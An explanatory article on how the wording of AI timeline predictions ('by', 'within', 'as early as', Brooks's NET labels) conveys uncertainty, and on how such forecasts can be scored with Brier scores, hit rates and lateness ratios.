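# How the wording of AI timeline predictions signals uncertainty, and how often near-term predictions come true

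## What makes a prediction about AI testable

People who build, study and invest in artificial intelligence (AI) often say when they expect it to reach some new level of ability. A timeline statement is a claim that a named AI event will, or could, happen by, at or after some time. The event is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, although speakers define it differently. Some timeline statements come from surveys and forecasting tournaments, where respondents attach a probability to a date. Others come from interviews, blog posts and conference talks, where the speaker says "next year" or "within ten years" without elaborating.

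Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, made a well-known prediction on 8 April 2024, in a live conversation on X with Nicolai Tangen, who manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk predicts AI will overtake human intelligence next year* (2024) quoted his "guess" that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had made a more tentative prediction with a longer horizon (the time between the day of a prediction and the date it names). In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they called it "conceivable that within the next ten years" AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

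### The parts of a timeline statement

To make a prediction about AI testable, the speaker needs to give an event, a deadline (the last day the event could happen for the prediction to be true), a probability, and any conditions.

Musk named an event but no way to recognise it. "Smarter than any one human" could mean a higher score than the best person on every written test, or better work than the best person in every job, and AI could manage the tests years before the jobs. His date has no last day either. "Around the end of next year" covers December 2025 and arguably March 2026. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, rendered it as "by the end of 2025", which is easier to score but is not what Musk said. Musk also gave a second version in the same conversation: if AGI means smarter than the smartest human, then "it's probably next year, within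 two years", as KSL's *Tesla's Musk predicts AI will be smarter than the smartest human* quoted him. So one interview yields a deadline near the end of 2025 and another in April 2026, and a year earlier he had said 2029. His only probability is "probably". His condition, as The Irish Times reported it, was that electricity and hardware keep up with the models' demands. He did not say how much supply would be enough, so a defender could blame the power grid for any miss. (The end of 2025 has passed, on most readings without such a system.)

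The OpenAI statement sets an exact deadline, 22 May 2033, for AI to reach both expert-level skill and corporate-scale output. But it calls this only "conceivable", which excludes nothing except the impossible. CBS News' *AI could be smarter than "experts" in 10 years, OpenAI CEO says* still called the passage "Altman's prediction". No outcome by 2033 could count against the statement, although its three authors could cite it if the event happens.

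By contrast, Masayoshi Son, the chief executive of the investment company SoftBank, gave a deadline but no probability. In October 2023 he said he believed that AGI, by which he means AI that surpasses human intelligence in almost all areas, will arrive within ten years, as CNN (2023) reported. In October 2026 an interviewer asked Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, whether humans might be gone in ten years. He answered "more than 50%", according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. His is the most complete of the four statements, although nobody would be left to score it if it came true.

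| Speaker | Event | Deadline | Probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human; no test | Around the end of 2025 | "Probably" | Enough electricity and hardware |
| Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, May 2023 | AI above expert level in most domains, with a giant company's output | 22 May 2033 | "Conceivable" | None stated |
| Son, October 2023 | AI that surpasses human intelligence in almost all areas | October 2033 | No number | None reported |
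| Soares, October 2026 | Humans no longer around | October 2036 | Over 50% | None reported |

Wording like this raises the questions of whether a listener can tell when the event will happen and how much the speaker knows. These questions are separate, because a person can confidently pick a date while knowing very little, or know a lot and still be able to offer only a wide range of dates.

### Dates as probabilities

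Someone who thinks carefully about an uncertain date ends up with a probability distribution, which is a list of periods and the chance of each, adding up to 100%. Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster holds the following beliefs about a well-defined AI event. The numbers are invented.

| Period | Chance that the event happens then | Chance that it has happened by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
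| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% (1% a year) | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

The modal date, meaning the single most likely one, is 2028. The median date, by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, falls in 2030. They differ because delays can run for decades while the event can't happen earlier than today. So a forecaster who names 2028 as the likeliest year also believes, quite consistently, that there is a 70% chance of still waiting when 2028 ends. (An average date doesn't exist here at all, since "never" has no date.)

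"Within ten years" corresponds to a single point on this distribution, the 76% chance that the event happens by the end of 2036, and leaves the other probabilities in the table unstated. Suppose a colleague also puts 55% on the end of 2030, but is certain that the event will happen between 2029 and 2032. Both people can truthfully say "probably by the end of 2030", so a listener couldn't tell from those words that the colleague claims to know far more.

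### Keeping score

A narrow distribution implies that the forecaster knows a lot, and one way to check this is calibration. Of all the events a well-calibrated person gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. Checking this takes many predictions, because even a perfectly calibrated person who makes ten independent claims at 70% will see five or fewer come true about 15% of the time. Ten results are therefore weak evidence, and a single result is almost none. Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, applied this principle in a public questionnaire, *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). It has about 30 questions, half asking for a probability and half for a range the respondent is 90% sure contains the answer, and Carlini promised to email people their old answers every year. He argues that stating confidence lets people see afterwards whether they were confidently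 wrong or just guessing.

Nobody has such a record for AGI itself. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that AGI is a one-time event and that no forecast of it has been resolved, meaning judged by a stated rule to have come true or not. They add that good calibration on short, well-specified questions, such as whether a model will pass 90% on a named test by 2025, may not carry over to long, vague ones.

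The Brier score puts a number on each prediction. Take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened by the deadline, 0 if it did not), and square the result:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose Anna and Ben make the same ten predictions and seven come true. Anna said 70% each time, so she has seven scores of 0.09 and three of 0.49, an average of 0.21. Ben said 95% each time, so he has seven scores of 0.0025 and three of 0.9025, an average of 0.27. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so Ben did worse than someone who claimed to know nothing, even though most of his predictions came true.

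When a speaker gives no probability, the scorer has to choose one, and the score depends on that choice. If Musk's "probably" meant 55%, a miss gives him a Brier score of 0.30, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst. If it meant 90%, a miss gives him 0.81. A scorer could defend reading OpenAI's "conceivable" as 5%, in which case a miss would score 0.0025, which is almost perfect.

This is why people who check public claims mostly fall back on the hit rate, the share of predictions past their deadline that came true on time. It needs no probabilities. It does need some care:

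- A low hit rate is no disgrace if the speaker only claimed low odds. Ten events at 20% each should produce about two hits.
- Predictions whose deadline lies ahead have to stay out, even the ones that have already come true. Otherwise the early successes get in while the slower cases wait outside, and the rate comes out too high.
- Speakers revise. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away and in October 2026 that it could be two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Read literally, those windows don't overlap: one closes in October 2029 and the other opens in December 2030. At most one can be right, and a scorer who keeps only the newest will never find out how the older one did.

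A bigger weakness of the hit rate is that it ignores the size of the error. If two companies each promise a product in twelve months, and one ships it after fourteen months and the other after eleven years, both have a hit rate of zero. Yet a customer could have planned around the two-month delay but not the ten-year one. The lateness ratio keeps this information by dividing the time an event actually took by the time the speaker predicted. It is 14/12, or about 1.2, for the first company and 132/12, or 11, for the second. An observer who knew that a speaker's ratio was usually near 1.2 could correct for it, so the speaker's forecasts would be useful despite a hit rate of zero. However, the same delay produces a lower ratio for a longer prediction. A one-year delay gives a ratio of 2 for a one-year prediction and 1.1 for a ten-year prediction, so it helps to give the delay in years as well.

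We can calculate only a minimum lateness for an overdue prediction that has not yet come true. Suppose someone said in January 2020 that an event would happen by January 2022, and it has not happened by October 2026. The prediction allowed 24 months and 81 have passed, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is already about 3.4 and grows every month. The final ratio is unknown until the event happens, and there is none if it never does. Statisticians call such cases censored. Leaving them out makes predictions look more accurate than they were. Suppose that of three one-year predictions, one came true after 12 months, one came true after 18, and one is still open after eight years. The average ratio is 1.25 for the two finished cases, but at least 3.5 when the open case is included. The median of all three is safer here because it stays at 1.5 however long the open case takes.

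### When nobody can agree that the event has happened

All of this arithmetic assumes that somebody can say whether the event took place, and for AGI that assumption fails. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Mondaq's *Special Edition* reported that Brockman conceded the term is a "gray, fuzzy thing". NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* noted that Huang had also announced AGI in March, in reply to a question about an AI that could build and run a billion-dollar company.

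Whether a prediction such as "AGI by the end of 2025" came true depends on the definition of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, would have to mark it true, since he and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI was already here. Huang might call it a few months late. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, would call it unfulfilled, because he thinks a general system should learn from far less data than today's models need. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* reports the views of both Agüera y Arcas and Bach, and notes that by some older definitions AGI came several years ago.

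The choice of event can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". Even within the RAND review, the definition of high-level machine intelligence varies. The summary defines it as machines that outperform humans at every task, while the chapter on definitions sets a much lower bar, systems that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. (The review discloses that language models drafted most of its prose and that people checked it.) The review also distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it affects the economy, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

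A testable prediction names an outcome that a hostile observer could check. Carlini contrasts "AIs can never reason", which no result can refute, with "An AI system will never beat a human at Go", which a single game refuted. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten very different tasks and agreed to treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and check whether it derives general relativity (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). Until someone assembles the training data and runs the test, his forecast remains as unresolved as Musk's.

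A prediction that names a test can still be ambiguous. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Astra's result therefore fulfils the prediction "an AI will score 90% by the end of 2026" with the adapter, but not yet with the standard software. Tests also change between versions. In a single-author preprint, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven systems on the old and new versions of a benchmark from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can complete. His fitted line implies that a doubling on the old scale corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, though with seven systems anything from 2.0 to 2.6 fits. A forecaster who used the old scale needs to say in advance how to convert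 to the new one.

A fully testable version of an executive's claim might therefore be: "70% that by 31 December 2028 a single AI system will have completed eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks, with Marcus and Brundage as judges." But what people can check this precisely is usually easier to achieve than what they care about. Sarma and colleagues think this shifts the dates on forecasting platforms earlier. In early 2026, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a site where anyone can post forecasts, was about 2033, under criteria that set a lower bar than many common definitions.

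## What "by", "within", "about" and "as early as" commit a speaker to

When everyone agrees on the event and only the date is in doubt, speakers mostly give the date in one of five forms: a point ("in 2029"), an upper limit ("by 2029", "within three years"), a lower limit ("not before 2029"), an earliest case ("as early as 2029", "it could come in 2029") or a range ("in three to five years"). Each form describes a different part of the speaker's probability distribution, so different outcomes would refute each one.

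### The five forms

Taken literally, "in 2029" is a very risky prediction, because an arrival in either 2028 or 2030 would make it false. Few speakers can mean it that way. If a speaker gives their most likely year a 20% chance, they must think a flat prediction of that year is 80% likely to be false. The year usually stands for a modal or median date, and the listener has to guess which. "About 2029" implies a margin of unspecified size. An arrival in 2030 would surely count as a success and one in 2045 surely wouldn't, but many of the years in between are open to dispute.

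"By" sets an upper limit on when an event will happen, and any probability attached to it is the total chance that the event happens on or before the deadline. The prediction is false only if the deadline passes without the event, so "by 2029" is still true if the event comes in 2027. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes a typical example from the inventor Ray Kurzweil: "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". (In that test, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart.) A speaker who doubts "by 2029" can be surer of "by 2050" and surer still of "by 2100", but the listener learns less from each later deadline about when to expect the event.

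"Not before 2029" claims that little or none of the probability lies before 2029. Only an earlier arrival can refute it, so the claim holds even if the event takes another century or never happens. A sceptic who makes only this kind of prediction, with dates a few years away, can therefore have an excellent hit rate without knowing much about when anything will happen.

"As early as 2029" names a date near the same edge of the distribution but commits the speaker to far less. It gives an arrival in 2029 some chance, without saying how much, so no delay can refute it. An arrival in 2027 would count against the claim, since the phrase suggests that 2029 is about the earliest plausible date. "It could come in 2029" doesn't suggest an earliest date. We can test such claims only in bulk. If someone says "could" about fifty unrelated events, meaning at least a 10% chance each time, and is right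 about the odds, the chance that none of them happens is at most about 1 in 200.

A prediction of "three to five years" sounds informative because it is wrong if the event comes either before or after that range. But speakers rarely say how likely they think the event is to fall within it. They might mean 90% or 50%, or only that their median is somewhere in the range. In that last case, they could consistently believe there is also a one-in-four chance that the event is more than twenty years away.

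*Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord for Forethought, quotes two predictions that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made in early 2025. In January he said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". That could mean that no other two years are as likely, or that the chance of an arrival in those two years is over 50%. A month later he combined a possible date with a deadline, saying that AI would amount to a new country of geniuses "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". No outcome can refute the "possibly", but Amodei will have been badly wrong about the deadline if 2030 ends without such AI.

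### One belief in several wordings

Suppose that in December 2026 a speaker gives an event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2033 and 80% by the end of 2046. If a journalist asks for a date, the speaker can give any of these three dates without changing their mind.

| Answer in December 2026 | What it reports | If the event still hasn't happened when the time is up |
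|---|---|---|
| "It could come next year" | 10% by the end of 2027 | The answer still stands |
| "It will come in about seven years" | The median date, the end of 2033 | It depends on how much "about" allows |
| "It will come within twenty years" | 80% by the end of 2046 | The answer was wrong |
| "It won't come next year" | 90% that 2027 ends without it | The answer was right |
| "It will come in one to twenty years" | 70% between the end of 2027 and the end of 2046 | The answer was wrong |

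Ord thinks a substantial part of the public disagreement about AI arises because the same view of the timeline can be worded in ways that sound contradictory. Someone who read "next year", "about seven years" and "within twenty years" in three newspapers would probably conclude that three experts disagreed, since the dates span nineteen years. Someone who saw "it could come next year" beside "it won't come next year" might even take the speakers for an enthusiast and a sceptic. Ord believes both that AI could transform the world in a few years, as people excited or frightened by it tend to say, and that ten to twenty years is likelier, as more conservative voices say.

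All of these answers leave out the 20% chance that the event happens after 2046 or never. The speaker could convey nearly everything in about five seconds by saying "10% by the end of next year, 50% by 2033, 80% by 2046".

### How coders of old predictions chose a date

Researchers who collect old predictions need to turn each phrase into a date that they can compare with other people's predictions.

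Armstrong and Sotala worked from 257 statements about AI, going back to the 1950s, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for AI with abilities comparable to a human's. Armstrong went through them and assigned each a single "median" date:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a stated 50% chance, he took that year.
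- For a collection of expert opinions, he took the median expert's date.
- If the speaker had dated only a weaker AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date without correcting it. The dataset had few of either, in roughly equal numbers.
- For phrases like "within thirty years" or "during this century", he read extracts from the source and judged whether the speaker meant a range or an end-date.

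The judgement calls can make a large difference. If someone said "within forty years" in 1990, the phrase alone doesn't settle whether to read it as a range, which gives 2010, or as an end date, which gives 2030. The paper found that predictions most commonly fell 15 to 25 years ahead, a band that includes 2010 but ends well before 2030.

A number in the original prediction isn't always the probability that the event will happen. In their introduction, Armstrong and Sotala credit Alan Turing with an estimate of "a 30% pass rate" on his test by 2000. The 30% describes how well the machine would do, and the estimate doesn't include the chance of it doing that well. Their later list of example timeline predictions gives Turing's as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000", which sounds both harder to achieve and more certain.

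A misunderstanding about the dataset also invalidated one of the paper's conclusions, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the problem to a mistake in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, agreed and explained that he had coded the data one way and that their meaning was then misunderstood. Grace could find the mistake because Armstrong and Sotala had put their data online.

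AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's finding, also recoded the predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes an edited set of 65, which leaves out duplicates, survey summaries and repeat predictions that one person made within ten years. Instead of a single median, each statement can have two dates, the year from which the speaker implies that AI is more likely than not and the year until which the speaker implies that it is less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives 2080 as the "less likely than not until" date and leaves the other blank, because the speaker hasn't said when AI becomes likely.

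This scheme avoids a problem that AI Impacts noted with the older midpoint rule, which could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, even though people probably mean much the same thing by both. The newer scheme can still mislead. A person who says that AI will "obviously exist before 3000AD" gets a "more likely than not from" date of 3000, but may expect AI this century. Likewise, if an interviewer asks somebody who expects AI in 2020 whether it will exist in 2060, the person will say yes, and the dataset will show 2060. AI Impacts therefore treats its "more likely than not from" dates as an upper bound on people's actual medians.

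In the edited set, the median prediction is 2030 under Armstrong's coding. Under the newer coding, it is 2033 for "less likely than not until" and 2037 for "more likely than not from". The typical predictor could therefore appear to expect AI seven years later simply because a different person interpreted the sentences.

For an individual the gap can be wider. The speaker described earlier gives a 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2033 and 80% by 2046. A coder who took "it could come next year" at face value would enter 2027. "Within twenty years" would become 2036 if the coder used the midpoint and 2046 if the coder used the end-date. Only "in about seven years" would be coded as the speaker's median, 2033, and it would be under either scheme.

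### Brooks's three labels

Coders would have an easier job if speakers said which form they meant. The roboticist Rodney Brooks does. On 1 January 2018, Brooks (2018) complained that pundits could make wild predictions about AI with no responsibility for being right or wrong, and he put explicit dates on his own so that readers could hold him to them. He used three labels:

- NET 2030, "no earlier than 2030", means that the event will not happen before that year.
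- BY 2030 means that it will happen by that year.
- NIML, "not in my lifetime", means that it will not happen before 2050, by which time Brooks would be 95.

Brooks sometimes gave both a NET ("no earlier than") and a BY date for the same event, which together make a window. A year later, Brooks (2019) explained how he would score them. An event at any time in 2018 fulfils BY 2018, and NET 2019 is right if the event has not happened by the end of 2018. An event in 2027 would therefore satisfy both NET 2027 and BY 2027. He colours a date green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic.

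Brooks's own comments show that a lower limit gives little information about when to expect something. He gave "no earlier than" (NET) 2036 for a flying car that any US resident with enough money could buy, and added that it might well not happen by 2050. He gave NET 2032 for people on Mars using cargo that had landed before them, and NET 2036 for a permanent colony. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, calls his Mars dates "wildly optimistic", but he still expects to mark both as "not wrong" when their years arrive. He anticipated this in 2019, when he said that he might one day use a paler blue for NET predictions that turned green and then went unfulfilled for years.

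A prediction can also be right about the start of a window but wrong about the end. Brooks predicted that paying customers would fly to the edge of space more often than once a week no earlier than (NET) 2022 and by (BY) 2026. The NET date was right. But Virgin Galactic last flew in June 2024 and is building a new vehicle, and in January 2026 Blue Origin paused its flights for two years, so Brooks has conceded that his BY date was too optimistic.

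Brooks's labels don't include a probability. A reader knows what would refute "NET 2036" but can't tell whether Brooks thought it 60% or 99% likely to hold. If the event happens before 2036, that could be bad luck or a serious mistake.

### The title of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It describes an AI company whose systems rapidly speed up their own development. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. The title looks like a point prediction, and it began as something close to one. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists 2027 as Kokotajlo's median date for AGI in January 2024, when the group started the scenario's first draft.

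By February 2025 Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. At the launch, Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the group kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal date and "because it would be annoying to change". Other members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four-fifths of the possibilities.

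Few people who hear a title also hear an explanation like that. After the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his prediction. The group objected that its authors had never been confident of 2027, and that the articles had compared an old mode with a new median. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030. That is about two and a half years later than his earlier median of 2028, which the group counts as the middle of that year, but it looks like a delay of three and a half years when measured from 2027.

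The newspapers also presented Lifland's forecast as Kokotajlo's. The model's website used Lifland's settings by default, and his median for AGI was about four years later than Kokotajlo's. The forecast shown was the date the model produces when every input is set to its median, which can differ a good deal from the median arrival date across many simulated runs. The group accepts some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It has added a paragraph to the scenario's foreword saying that it was never confident of 2027.

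A detailed story needs dates, and the most likely year is a defensible choice. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that his group had seen no good scenarios that played events all the way through, but he acknowledged the trade-off that a detailed claim is less likely to be true than a vague one. Even the most likely year can be improbable. In the distribution that Ord reports for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2027 and 27% by 2028, his modal year. His median is 2030. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made its timelines slightly shorter. Ord expects that if 2027 passes quietly, many people will write the group off, because so much of the press treated an illustrative scenario as a sharp prediction.

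### Ord's case for a broad range

Ord thinks most people should have "broad" timelines, meaning distributions that spread over decades, rather than short or long ones. He would prefer forecasters not to sum up their beliefs in a single year. One reason is that well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow distribution has to assume that most of the others see things less clearly. Another is that the experts' own distributions are broad. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, yet his 80% interval, the span from the 10% point to the 90% point, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Epoch AI, a research organisation, summarised leading estimates in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide.

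Ord's median estimate is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

His appeal to disagreement is slightly at odds with his view that much of the disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. Disagreement of that kind gives nobody a reason to widen their range, but some of the disagreement is real. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil all forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians were very different even though their distributions overlapped a lot.

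Ord says it would be a mistake for a minister who hears a range of 3 to 100 years to treat every policy as equally defensible, or to wait for better evidence. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also doubts that the uncertainty will clear up before the events arrive, and by then only the bluntest responses will be left.

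He wants people to divide the range into periods and prepare for each according to its probability and what they could achieve in it. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance that the AI arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. A planner who prepared only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

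Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value. But he also thinks that work on AI safety is worth more now, while few people do it, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

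The reply works because Ord has probabilities for dates inside his range. He could not have decided whether to write the book from "between 3 and 100 years" alone. The speaker who gives a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2033 could make a similar estimate. If the 40% in between is spread evenly over the six years, the chance of arrival by the end of 2031 is about 37%, so a five-year project that starts in December 2026 would keep about 63% of its value. Someone who had heard only "within twenty years" could not calculate this.

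## Whether a longer horizon means less knowledge

According to a popular rule of thumb, the number of years in a prediction indicates how the research is going. The best-known version is a table Randall Munroe drew in 2009 for his webcomic xkcd, which translates researchers' estimates of when a new technology will reach consumers. "Five years" means they have solved the interesting research problems and assume the rest is just business. "Ten years" means they haven't finished inventing the technology. "25+ years" means nobody has conclusively proved it impossible. Munroe adds in the caption that a technology that is "20 years away" will stay 20 years away indefinitely. *Researcher Translation*, a page on the fan commentary site explain xkcd, gives fusion power as an example. People had conceived of it by 1946, and the first commercial plant is supposedly still twenty years away.

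The cartoon claims that people who give longer horizons know less about what remains to be done, and that short horizons shrink as time passes while long ones don't. The second claim is easier to check because we can ask the same person again. Suppose someone says in 2026 that a technology will arrive in 2046. If she still says 2046 in 2036, her horizon has shrunk normally, from twenty years to ten. If she now says 2056, it is still twenty years, and if she says 2066, it has grown to thirty.

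### Three ways to mean "twenty years"

All three answers can come from a sensible person. They depend on what that person believes about the work that remains.

**Known steps.** Suppose an engineer has twenty one-year jobs left, all of which she knows how to do. After ten years, ten jobs are left and her predicted completion date hasn't changed. If she is too optimistic and every job takes 1.5 times as long as she says, her horizon still shrinks by eight months a year, while her completion date slips by four months a year.

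**A constant chance.** A scientist needs a discovery that could come in any year, and past failures tell him nothing about when. The hazard rate, meaning the chance that an event happens in the next short period given that it hasn't happened yet, stays the same. If that rate is λ per year, the chance of still waiting after *t* years is

S(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*)

The median wait is the time it takes for this chance to fall to one half, which is ln 2 / λ, or about 0.693 / λ. If λ is about 3.5% a year, the median wait is twenty years. After ten years without the discovery, the rate is still 3.5%, so the median wait from then is still twenty years. Physicists describe radioactive atoms the same way. A carbon-14 atom that has survived for ten thousand years has the same half-life as a new one.

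A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) explained the idea with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 rolls on average, and should still expect to need 20 more just before the successful roll. They can know in advance that this estimate will eventually be badly wrong, but they cannot improve it.

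**An unknown chance.** Another scientist also needs a discovery, but doesn't know how hard it is. She thinks the hazard rate is 5% a year on average, though it could be much higher or close to zero. Each year of failure is evidence that the problem is one of the hard ones. If her beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5%, averaging e^(−λ*t*) over all the possible rates gives

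S(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *t*/20)

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 puts the chance that an AI milestone is more than *t* years away at 20 / (20 + *t*). This chance falls to one half at twenty years, so she says "twenty years". After *s* years without success, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is (20 + *s*) / (20 + *s* + *t*), which falls to one half when *t* = 20 + *s*. So after ten years her median wait is thirty years, and her date has moved from 2046 to 2066.

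| Belief about the remaining work | Median wait in 2026 | Middle half of the distribution | Chance of still waiting in 2036 | Median wait in 2036, if still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known steps | 20 years | A few years either side of 20 | Nearly 100% | 10 years |
| Constant chance, 3.5% a year | 20 years | 8 to 40 years | 71% | 20 years |
| Unknown chance, 5% a year on average | 20 years | 7 to 60 years | 67% | 30 years |

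Predictions with the same horizon can rest on very different amounts of knowledge, and even a long-range prediction can rest on a lot. For example, astronomers expect Halley's comet to return in 2061, and the 35-year horizon doesn't mean they are guessing.

Armstrong and Sotala make a similar distinction between "grind" and "insight". Grind is hard work and money, and people are fairly good at predicting it. Video game publishers, for instance, often announce release dates that are too early but rarely absurd. Insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though they know exactly what needs proving, and for AI we don't know what the missing insights are. Armstrong and Sotala argue that before we trust a prediction based on grind, the predictor has to show that grind is enough, which many never try to do. People who predict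 that AI will arrive when computers match the brain's operations per second treat AI as grind and ignore any ideas that might be missing, so a short horizon can come from overlooking the hardest part of the problem.

### When a receding date shows a mistake

Someone who assumes a constant chance of discovery should expect to postpone their median date. In the example, there is a 71% chance that the discovery hasn't happened by 2036 and the median moves to 2056. But they can't expect their probability for a fixed deadline to fall on average. In 2026 they give 50% to a discovery by 2046. By 2036, there is a 29% chance that it has happened, which raises that probability to 100%, and a 71% chance that it hasn't, which lowers it to 29%. The average is 0.29 × 100% + 0.71 × 29%, which is still 50%. A forecaster who already knows which way this average will move should change the forecast today.

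A predicted date that keeps moving back shows a mistake if the speaker claimed to know the remaining steps. If a company says that only engineering remains and five years later still predicts the same wait, either its list of steps was incomplete or nobody was working on them.

Repeating a short horizon too many times is also a bad sign. If someone keeps giving a median wait of *M* years and is right about the odds, the chance that the event still hasn't happened after *T* years is 2^(−*T*/*M*):

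- "Twenty years", repeated for sixty years: 1 in 8
- "Five years", repeated for thirty years: 1 in 64
- "One year", repeated for seven years: 1 in 128

Bad luck could explain the fusion physicists' missed predictions, but it is a much less likely explanation for Elon Musk's repeated "next year" for driverless cars. The calculation assumes that the speaker meant a median date, with a 50% chance of arrival by then. If "it could come next year" meant a 10% chance, seven misses in a row would happen almost half the time.

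### The cluster at 15 to 25 years

The obvious test would compare the accuracy of long-range and short-range predictions. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy tried to study old forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reports that this yielded little of value, partly because forecasters had often worded their predictions too vaguely to judge. Without that comparison, the remaining tests are indirect.

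Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 timeline predictions and found that people in every period favoured roughly the same horizon. If the whole field had been working through known steps, predictions from 2010 should have had shorter horizons than predictions from 1980. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to "experts", 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from "non-experts". The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

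The spreadsheet error invalidated the comparison of experts with non-experts. As AI Impacts explained, the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Eight columns recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and one of them, "expert authority", covered experts who gave no reasons and, apparently, non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who used a model or an argument went into the other group. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good appeared in both groups because they had made several predictions and had given reasons for only some of them.

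Armstrong then counted the predictions in AI Impacts' edited dataset again, this time by what the predictors did for a living:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

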